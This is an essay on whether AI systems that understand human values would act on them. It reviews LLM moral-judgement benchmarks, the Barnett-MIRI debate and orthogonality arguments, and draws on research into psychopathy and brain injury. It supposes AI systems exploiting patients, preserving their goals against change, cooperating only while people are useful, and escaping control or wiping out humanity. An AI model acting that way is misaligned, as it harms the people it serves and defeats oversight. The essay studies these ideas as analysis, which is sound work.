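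For language models, the best reply is probably that human writing contains the missing assumptions. People apologise for lapses, explain that they were too tired to think, and complain about habits they wish they could break. A model that learns to predict this writing learns how people distinguish wishes from mistakes, and should find the anti-rational patient as implausible as a nurse would. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assumptions come from the people who wrote the text. Writing helps less where people disagree, though. One doctor might think the patient's choice is reasonable, while another thinks she is too tired to do what she really wants.

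### Why the theorems don't settle motivation

A system can learn all these distinctions and still give them no weight. In the world-model theorems, the goal is an input, and much the same reasoning applies whether the goal is kind or cruel. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse of their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any utility function over the same variables. A system that could predict when patients feel trapped by their treatment could use that knowledge to design a machine that gives them more freedom, or a contract they would be afraid to cancel. The same separation of knowledge from goals arises when developers train systems on arbitrary rewards.

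Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, but doesn't show how the agent uses it. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that limited observations of an agent can also leave people unsure what it believes about the world. A system that has treated patients well so far might therefore treat them quite differently when conditions change.

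## Do language models understand values better as they become more capable?

The theorems can't show what today's language models have learned about values, but researchers have tested some of it directly. In the easiest tests, a model has to recognise a value or make the choices that people make, which takes little more than value knowledge. Tests of value understanding, in which the model has to give reasons or deal with new cases, are harder to design.

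Several of the studies measure a model's capability by its size, meaning the number of weights (or "parameters") in the network. Size is only a rough guide, because a well-trained small model can outperform a larger one from a few years earlier.

### Recognising a value

Models are good at recognising a value when someone tells them what to look for. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with thousands of descriptions of a person choosing between two AI tools. In one, a user needs help reviewing contracts. One tool tries to limit harm to the people involved but may leave old mistakes uncorrected, and the other reliably corrects its mistakes. People who knew which values the two options were meant to express could tell which was which 98% of the time, and language models were also highly accurate. More capable models also tend to score higher on ETHICS,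 a benchmark of moral knowledge.

This is the simplest form of value knowledge, since the question names the value. A system could pick out the brochure that appeals to patients' independence without being able to say what would make a particular patient more independent.

### Matching human judgement

Researchers can also compare a model's moral choices with people's. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. The choice might be between an elderly passenger and a young pedestrian, or between people crossing the road legally and people crossing illegally. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 5,000 or 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 models and model settings, ranging from 270 million to a trillion parameters.

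Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people at risk, changed a model's choices. This gives nine numbers for the model, to compare with nine for the average human. The distance D between the two sets shrinks as the model's size S grows, roughly in proportion to

S^(−0.10)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore reduces the distance by about 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

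Size explains only about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to people, especially among small models. Newer models were no closer than older ones once Takemoto allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear. Takemoto also had to use outside estimates of commercial models' sizes.

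This is fairly good evidence that larger models make choices more like the average person's. But the average person isn't always a good standard. One of the nine factors is social status. If people on average prefer to save an executive over a homeless man, a model that treats the two alike will match people's choices less closely, though few of us would say it understands the value of life less well.

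Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that the moral judgments of more capable models differed more from those of people. The study uses moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, which sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a teenage boy laughing at an amputee on the subway, or an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. He then compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

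The models broadly agreed with the Americans surveyed about which kinds of behaviour were worse. But on average they were harsher about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Kirgis calls these results preliminary, because they rest on few models and a single human survey, and the study can't show which stage of training causes the difference. Kirgis suggests that the models may be more lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage.

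Both findings could be right. Takemoto's smallest models may have chosen erratically, which left larger ones a lot of room to improve. Most of the models Kirgis tested could probably follow the scenes easily, so the remaining differences between them may reflect what their developers rewarded.

Both studies asked the models for their own verdicts, not for predictions of what people would say. A model that sees little wrong with the disloyal employee may still know that many Americans would mind, so moving away from the human average is weak evidence of worse value knowledge. It would be more informative to ask each model how wrong it thinks the behaviour is and, separately, how wrong most Americans would think it is. A dialysis company that wants to know what its patients object to needs the second answer.

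### Giving reasons

A model's reasons for a value judgment are harder to score than the judgment itself. In the 2023 ValueDCG test, another model graded the explanations, so an explanation could score well just by sounding like a good one.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models only sound as if they are reasoning. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas. In the most famous, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Another language model classified each of more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. At stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and their own interests. At stages 3 and 4, they think about what others expect and what the rules require. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

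Kasat and colleagues estimate that about half of people reason at stage 4 and only about a fifth at stages 5 and 6, while 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. Larger models scored slightly higher, but the lowest average for any model was 5.00, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking the models to think step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

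The study shows that even a small model can talk about universal rights, so such talk is poor evidence of understanding. The study gives less support to the claim that the models lack understanding, because they learned from the writing of adults, including philosophers, and have no obvious reason to pass through the same stages as a child. Kasat and colleagues also think it suspicious that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. But the stage describes only the kind of argument a model used, so a model could appeal to principles in every dilemma and still apply different principles to a theft and a broken promise.

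More worryingly, some models gave reasons that did not fit their choices. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, for example, often gave stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1, so greater capability of that kind may help. However, it is hard to say which stage a choice belongs to, because a person at any stage could defend either stealing the drug or leaving it alone.

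### Weighing one wrong against another

A system that understands moral reasons should weigh them consistently. If it treats physical harm as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should treat physical harm as worse than disloyalty. Without this property, called transitivity, no ranking of the wrongs could explain the system's choices.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models' moral judgments were transitive. They described two wrongs at a time, drawn from seven kinds, and asked which was worse. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer rather than collecting single replies. They used six groups of stories, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which made 12 tests per model and 60 in total.

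In 36 of the 60 tests, the model's more probable answers all fitted a single ranking, but the model gave at least 90% probability to every answer the ranking required in only eight of those. Only 13 tests fitted the alternative explanation that a model has several consistent rankings and picks one at random each time.

Passing 36 of 60 tests is much better than random answers would do. Seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs, which can be answered in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways. Only 5,040 of these, about one in 400, fit a ranking. But in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or whether the answers fitted one at all. For one group of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the options in one order, and as the second least bad with the order swapped. GPT-5.2 did best, but its results stayed the same in only three of its six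 groups.

Averaging a model's answers can hide how much they depend on the order of the options. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to "physical harm is worse" when physical harm comes first, and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild but steady preference, even though the model's answer flips with the order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 tests, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual test.

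The four models' average rankings were nearly identical, so the models probably share a weak tendency learned from similar text. But a nurse who asks a model for advice gets one answer, not the average of 12. Takemoto and Kirgis also averaged over many questions, so a model could look close to people in their studies and still vary just as much from one case to the next.

The models had to answer immediately and might have been more consistent if they had been able to reason first. People's moral choices can also depend on the order of the options. The study did not compare larger and smaller models, so it doesn't show whether consistency improves with capability. Even a consistent model might not understand values, because it could rank wrongs by something with no moral content, such as how violent the words sound.

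### Carrying a value to a new case

The main part of the *Deep Value Benchmark* comes closer to testing value understanding. Suppose that, over several choices, a patient always chooses an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that treats people fairly and writes casually. Either the value or the style could explain her choices. The test then swaps the styles, so that the assistant that avoids harm writes casually and the fair one writes formally. A model that has read her earlier choices must predict which she will pick. If it generalizes from the value, it will predict the assistant that avoids harm, and if it generalizes from the style, it will predict the fair one.

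Ashkinaze and colleagues built many such cases from 11 values, including keeping promises, justice and respect for tradition. They paired the values with features that people had judged shallow and fairly neutral. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 earlier choices before making a prediction.

Across 104,725 predictions, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse than chance, so the models had found a pattern in the person's choices, usually the surface feature, rather than guessing. Reading 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to only 33%, and asking them to think step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because the models focused on the surface features in their written reasoning.

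Larger models did slightly worse overall. The researchers compared five pairs of models, each pair from the same family, and the smaller model did better in three. In one set of runs, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 37% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 24%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40% and its lighter version scored 34%. There is no sign that size helps, but the disadvantage is too small and uneven to show that size does much harm.

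The score of 30% is less bad than it sounds, because the earlier choices support both explanations equally well. A patient who has chosen the formal assistant 40 times may simply like formal writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. They also describe the perfect overlap between value and style as a worst case, since in real life the patient would sometimes meet a casual assistant that avoided harm, and her choice would help show which mattered more to her. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw score. In a separate check, people correctly predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but they were doing a different task because they already knew which value the user preferred.

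The models could recognise a value when someone named it, but they tended not to infer it from a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that choosing between the two explanations requires an assumption about people, such as that they usually care more about avoiding harm than about an assistant's tone. These models mostly failed to make that assumption, although human writing supports it.

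The newest of the nine models came out in April 2025, and none was designed to reason at length before answering. Models have improved so much since then that the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The poor results from step-by-step prompts are a reason not to assume that reasoning models would pass, but the models tested lacked the training that makes such reasoning effective. The researchers also did not train any model on this task, so it is unknown how easily a developer could correct the habit.

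### Did the early warnings concern knowledge?

People have argued since 2023 about whether the good moral judgement of language models should make us less worried about AI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett argues that it should make us less worried about one problem, which is getting usable judgements of outcomes from a machine. An AI that merely understood values might lie or stay silent, whereas people could in principle take a function that rates how good any outcome is and give it to another system as a goal. Barnett thinks GPT-4 was on the way to providing such a function, with judgement about as good as an ordinary person's.

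Barnett cites several MIRI writings that treated specifying human values to a machine as difficult. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a machine throws her out of it, because the wish left out almost everything that mattered. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a pretty realistic picture of AI, as fiction goes. Barnett did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

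Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because a complicated goal is harder to get into an AI's preferences, and a small error could be disastrous. He thought that getting the same information into the AI's predictions doesn't solve this problem, and compared it to using smoother ball bearings to build a perpetual motion machine.

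Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. But he said they had never argued that alignment was hard because AI was bad at language, so its progress did not remove any of their reasons for concern. He also doubted that GPT-4's judgement was much use. He argued that programmers could already write a short program to phone a random person and ask whether a plan was good, and nobody thought this would make a superintelligence safe.

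Soares was not surprised that language models answered ethical questions well, because he recalled predicting, a year or two before GPT-4, that these questions would be no harder for them than others. He thought a more relevant test would be to train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. If its answer included both the difficulty of stating a good goal directly and an indirect method, such as working out what people would want if they knew more, that would be at least some evidence of the ability he cared about.

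Barnett objected that all three had misread him, since he had said from the start that MIRI expected AIs to understand values. He pointed to an Arbital passage, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written, about a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. According to the passage, such a function would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence, but every formal proposal for finding one had failed by 2017. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only motivation was ever supposed to be difficult. However, the function would have to capture value "in all its glory", which requires far more than GPT-4's common sense.

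Part of the dispute is about what "human values" means. Barnett means roughly what people say when asked, and GPT-4 could report that quite well. Yudkowsky often means what people would value if they knew much more and had thought for much longer. The comparisons by Takemoto and Kirgis can't measure how well models understand values in this second sense, because their standard is what people chose or said at the time.

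How accurate a judge needs to be also depends on how it is used. A model that agrees with patients 95% of the time could give a dialysis company useful advice about its designs. But if a powerful system searches millions of designs for the one that this model rates highest, it may well find one that the model has misjudged. This is another example of Goodhart's law. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index similarly scored GPT-5.5 too highly. A judge with the tendency that Ashkinaze and colleagues found would be especially likely to rate a bad design highly if it had the right surface features.

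Barnett seems right that one part of the problem was easier than MIRI had suggested. People can now describe an outcome in plain language and get a fairly sensible judgement of it from a language model, before anyone has built a superintelligence. In 2010, Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to someone who wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. That claim now looks badly wrong. But Barnett's critics are right that their main fear never depended on AI being ignorant, as MIRI's 2017 analogy with contraceptives shows.

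A year later, Barnett restated his case, saying that many people around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This claim concerns what models do as well as what they know, so tests of moral knowledge can't settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares now discuss the effect of human data directly in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that humanlike concepts might become mixed with whatever drives an AI, but they still expect most such drives to end badly for people, because a good outcome would require an AI to care about the right things in exactly the right way.

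## Would understanding values move a capable system to act on them?

A system that understands why dialysis patients hate feeling trapped might still use that knowledge to trap them. Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would be moved to act on what it understood, or at least that nobody should assume otherwise. They differ mainly on where the motive would come from.

### Questioning its own goals

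Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look to the ability to reflect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which is more than skill at reaching a given goal.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.
3. People who do this sometimes give up a goal and act differently, and there is no obvious reason why a more intelligent agent couldn't.
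4. So an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could also give up a dangerous goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program whose goal is to win at Go. In stories about AI risk, such a program might rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. To come up with these plans, it would have to think about more than the board. They see no principled reason why a program that can do that couldn't also notice that some things matter more than winning, as an adult does when she lets a child win. They conclude only that the standard argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction fails, not that such an AI would be good. They accept that a less reflective system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

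Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but argues that it would judge any alternative by its current goal. An AI that wants paperclips and is considering a switch to preserving ecosystems would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer would almost always be to keep its current goal. Dung likewise argues that being able to reconsider a goal does not give a system a motive to change it.

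This reply works well for an AI with one clear final goal that governs every decision, including decisions about goals. It is less convincing as a claim about every possible AI, as Häggström partly concedes. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

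People seem to revise their goals. Häggström suggests that they do so because they are confused about what they want. Dung offers two other explanations. The first is that people's real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This explanation seems weak, since hunger strikers have starved themselves for a cause. The second is that AI systems may differ from people, because training can fix a system's goal independently of its ability to reason.

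That may be true of a system trained from scratch on a single reward. A language model picks up many tendencies from human writing and later training, and may have no single final goal to protect. Suppose training has given the dialysis system a tendency to raise sales and a tendency to be honest with patients. These conflict when a contract is likely to mislead patients, and a system that thinks hard about the conflict could favor either one. So Müller and Cannon are right that a capable system won't necessarily keep its first goal, but their argument gives little reason to expect the new goal to be better. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an AI's goal as changing over time until it settles on one of several stable goals. Designers would then have to choose a starting goal that leads to a good stable one.

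### Learning ethics along with everything else

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives ethics a role much earlier, while the system is still learning:

1. Much of what people call general intelligence is social, because people learn and solve problems largely by sharing knowledge and work.
2. To take full part in this, an agent has to model other people's goals, and has to trust and cooperate before it has proof that others will do the same.
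3. Responding well to ethical concerns depends on the same abilities and dispositions.
4. So ethical sensitivity could be a deep feature of highly general intelligence, and hard to remove without damaging the rest.

Railton draws on studies showing that toddlers in their second year will try, without encouragement or reward, to help a stranger who is failing at a task. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Brain imaging also suggests that ethical judgement relies heavily on regions that people use for remembering, imagining the future and working out what others think, rather than on a separate moral organ.

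He grants that manipulative people can be clever and successful. But exploiting a community that shares its knowledge is different from building one. A fleet of self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if the cars pooled their data than if each kept its data for its own advantage.

Dung replies that Railton links intelligence to moral ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. This reply isn't quite fair to Railton, because a disposition to cooperate is more than an ability. But cooperation can serve almost any goal, and the cars would pool their data just as readily if they were delivering stolen goods.

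Language models also pose a problem for the second premise. A child has to trust people in order to learn to talk, but a model learns from text that millions of cooperating people have already written, so it can use a community's knowledge without helping to sustain the community. Railton's argument may apply better to a future system that has to work with people for years to make discoveries. Such a system would have good reason to keep its commitments to the engineers and nurses it works with, but less reason to care about a patient who has nothing to offer it.

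### Making a goal coherent

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to get from an ordinary goal to ethics by way of consistency. His argument has six steps:

1. A goal of any complexity is too detailed for programmers to write down, so the AI has to learn what its own goal is.
2. It can't check the details against some deeper goal, so it has to look for the version that best fits everything else it believes and wants.
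3. A coherent plan has to fit the goals of the agent's future selves.
4. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant.
5. The same connection runs backwards, so the AI's designers count as its ancestors and their goals help to determine its own.
6. The designers' goals are connected in turn with other people's, and looking for coherence among everyone's goals is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

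Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether clips count if nobody can use them because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more clips. An AI that asked why its designers wanted paperclips would probably conclude that they wanted useful ones.

The first two steps are fairly persuasive, and language models do something similar when they work out what a vague request is for. The fifth and sixth are much weaker. An AI has a reason to consider its descendants' goals, because its descendants will carry out its plans, but by then its designers may not be able to help or hinder it. Petersen connects agents mainly through shared goals, so it isn't clear why the connection should extend to people with different goals. Coherence doesn't guarantee decency either, and Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan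 Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. If his six steps were independent, each would have to be about 82% likely to give that result (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30), which seems high for the last two. He also accepts that the argument wouldn't apply if programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, because the AI would have no goal left to learn.

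### If there are moral facts

The boldest argument appeals to moral truth. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moral internalism, in its strong form, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Together with an assumption about knowledge, they seem to settle the matter:

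1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Intelligent agents can discover them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Häggström calls this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but says that most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if it were.

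Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, to show that these views are respectable. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Of these specialists, 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, which says that a person can make a sincere moral judgement without being motivated by it. Fewer presumably accept both realism and internalism. The share would be about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) if the two opinions were unrelated, and lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to be externalists. These figures show how many specialists hold the views, not how likely the views are to be true.

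Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh that motivation. An AI might not be normal in the relevant way, or it might want to make sales more than it wants to do right.

Dung's main reply works even against the strong form. It uses the amoralist, an imaginary person who gives good moral advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that she is making a genuine moral judgement when she says "I ought to help". On their view, she doesn't quite mean the words or hasn't fully grasped the concept. The same would apply to a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that its statement was not a sincere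 moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

A realist might object that the machine would then lack a piece of moral knowledge, and so would be less intelligent than the argument requires. The realist may be right, but a machine with that gap could still predict what people would approve of, or run a factory. Dung's reply therefore seems right, and internalism bears more on how to describe such a machine than on whether anyone could build it.

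Even an AI that always acted on the moral truth might be bad for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. If so, a superintelligence that knew and cared about this might rearrange all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

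Psychopathy is the human condition that most resembles the amoralist's. It is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and guilt, and often persistent antisocial behaviour. If people with psychopathy judge right and wrong as well as anyone else, that would be good evidence that moral understanding can exist without much moral motivation.

A well-known 1995 study by James Blair suggested that psychopaths don't understand moral values. Blair tested whether ten psychopathic and ten other patients in British secure hospitals could distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it but hitting would not. The psychopathic patients largely failed to draw this distinction. They tended to treat both kinds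 of act as wrong whatever the teacher said, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare. Blair attributed these results to a lack of empathy. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the study as influential, but it was very small.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts in a test were moral wrongs, and asked them to sort the acts into the two kinds. They gave the proportion to discourage answers meant to impress. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts.

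*Psychopaths and blame* argues that the change also made the test easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in people's answers, and a clever person can work out how others use the word "moral" without seeing what is wrong with hitting. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did worse on the test, although the total score made no difference. Language models raise a familiar version of this problem, because they too may sort the acts correctly by working out how people use the word.

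In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups thought it less acceptable to harm someone through physical contact than at a distance, even when both acts would save more lives, and the psychopathic offenders' overall pattern of judgements matched that of the other groups. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. However, the dilemmas tested only whether they know the difference, and the evidence that they don't care is mostly the offenders' record of behaviour.

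Other researchers have asked about judgement and choice separately. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) states its main result in its title. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites this study and a similar finding, in which psychopathy was associated with a greater willingness to choose the act that saves more lives but not with judging it more acceptable. It also cites evidence that psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant. These participants only said what they would do, which is much weaker evidence than observing what they do.

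Some evidence also points to a gap in understanding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) tested members of the public and found that psychopathy did affect judgements about causing emotional distress. It attributes the earlier normal results to the use of standard dilemmas, which test abstract principles that people can apply without much feeling for the victim. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports a broad range of abnormalities in the moral reasoning of juvenile offenders. It suggests that adults may have matured or become better at giving acceptable answers.

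*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that tried to determine whether psychopathic people judge dilemmas differently because their own standards differ or because they misunderstand society's. Researchers gave American online workers a set of dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differ only in their own standards, they should predict society's verdict as well as anyone. The results suggested that both explanations play a part.

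On balance, people high in psychopathy know most of what others consider wrong, but their behaviour suggests that they care about it much less than other people do. This shows that humans can know about values without being strongly motivated to act on them. It is weaker evidence that humans can understand values without that motivation, because people high in psychopathy also seem not to fully grasp other people's distress.

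Psychopaths aren't good models of a ruthlessly effective AI. Railton points out that they often have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others. He takes this as a sign that ethical and practical abilities develop together. But a brain abnormality could damage both abilities even if neither depends on the other.

### When people can't put a value on anything

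In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described tests of a man known as EVR. At 35, he had lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain, in an operation for a tumour. His IQ was still well above average, but he could no longer hold a job, went bankrupt after a business venture with a partner his friends distrusted, and divorced twice. He could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

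Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of social life. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward situations, predict the consequences of people's actions, plan how to reach social goals and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people of a similar background, or better, yet he managed his own affairs disastrously.

One patient isn't much evidence, but laboratory work with others found something similar. In a 1997 experiment by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried occasional large losses, for an average net loss of $250 per ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card but produced an average net gain of $250 per ten. Healthy people moved to the better decks, often before they could say why, but six patients with damage to this region did not. Three of those patients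 eventually explained correctly which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

A 2005 study by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah complicates this explanation. The bad decks look better at first, and the study found that such patients did much better when the losses came early. The patients' main difficulty may therefore be changing a preference once they have formed it. On either explanation, their preferences no longer changed to match what they knew.

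These cases suggest why open-ended work needs some way of assigning value. In Saver and Damasio's tests, someone else had set the question, and EVR only had to produce options and predictions. When a diner is choosing a restaurant, nobody tells them which considerations matter or when to stop comparing menus. More knowledge can make the choice harder, because it adds considerations. The dialysis company's system would be in a similar position if it could predict every consequence of 500 designs but had no tendency to prefer one to another.

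But EVR also had trouble with decisions about dinner and investments, which had little to do with morality. He seemed to lack any usable sense of better and worse. A completely selfish person can choose a restaurant quickly, and a system that ranks dialysis machines by expected sales can finish its design on time. So the cases support the idea that a capable agent must value something, but they don't show that it must value what is good for other people. They also involve human brains, and an AI could rank options quite differently.

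Early injuries give Railton's view more support. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had damaged this part of the brain before they were 16 months old. Like many patients with later injuries, both had normal general intelligence but behaved badly towards others. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children. This suggests that, in people, caring about outcomes may be part of how moral knowledge develops. Language models have acquired a lot of that knowledge by predicting text, so they may not need to care about outcomes to develop it.

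### Are more intelligent people more cooperative?

Studies of cooperation offer some support for the idea that intelligence improves behaviour. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Garett Jones's *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which students at American universities played the game repeatedly. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

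Comparisons between universities are limited because universities differ in many ways besides intelligence. In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos divided participants into groups by their scores on an intelligence test. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but over time cooperation rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others. The difference disappeared when each game was likely to end sooner, which made a good reputation less valuable.

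The more intelligent players were evidently better at seeing that cooperation would benefit them. Railton also cites a finding that people with manipulative personalities are more likely to play trust games in the "economically rational" way, keeping what they can. If intelligence helps mainly by showing when decency is to one's advantage, an intelligent AI may treat people well only as long as it needs them.

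### What people expect of intelligent machines

People who haven't studied these arguments may still have a view about how intelligence and morality are related. Myers and Everett studied such views in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In most of the experiments, participants read a short description of an AI and judged what it would be like. Several also asked them about a man called Tom. Participants expected both the AI and Tom to be more moral when they were described as more intelligent.

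"Moral" could just mean "good at understanding right and wrong", which would be reasonable to expect from a more intelligent machine. So in three of the experiments, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the AI or Tom was working towards.

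In one of these experiments, 362 people rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, described as having very low intelligence. They then read about a breakthrough that made it or him superhumanly intelligent, and rated it or him again. On a seven-point scale, expected moral competence rose by about 2.5 points for both. Expected moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points for the AI and 0.84 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed. People seem more willing to believe that a highly intelligent man might be dishonest than to believe the same of a highly intelligent machine.

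Another 365 people were asked directly how such a breakthrough would change OmegaAI or Tom. They expected moral motivation to increase in both cases, but less than competence. They also expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations may be consistent, since a well-meaning but very powerful system could still do a lot of harm by mistake. People who expected a larger rise in motivation also expected a larger rise in trust, so inferring moral motivation from intelligence could affect how carefully people check a system.

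The experiments probably overstate how firmly people believe this. Participants had almost nothing to judge OmegaAI by except how intelligent it was. A machine of very low intelligence may also seem to have no motives at all, in which case any improvement would look like a gain in moral motivation. One of the three questions about motivation asked whether the AI was unbiased and impartial, which people could easily take as a question about competence. All the participants in the five main experiments were from the UK.

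Myers and Everett accept that inferring good values from capability may often give the right answer at present, because more capable models tend to match human moral judgements more closely. They attribute this largely to developers' safety training rather than to intelligence itself. A company that chose its dialysis system by capability alone could therefore get good results for years by luck, then buy a highly capable model whose developer had skipped that training.

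## Do models act on the values they can describe?

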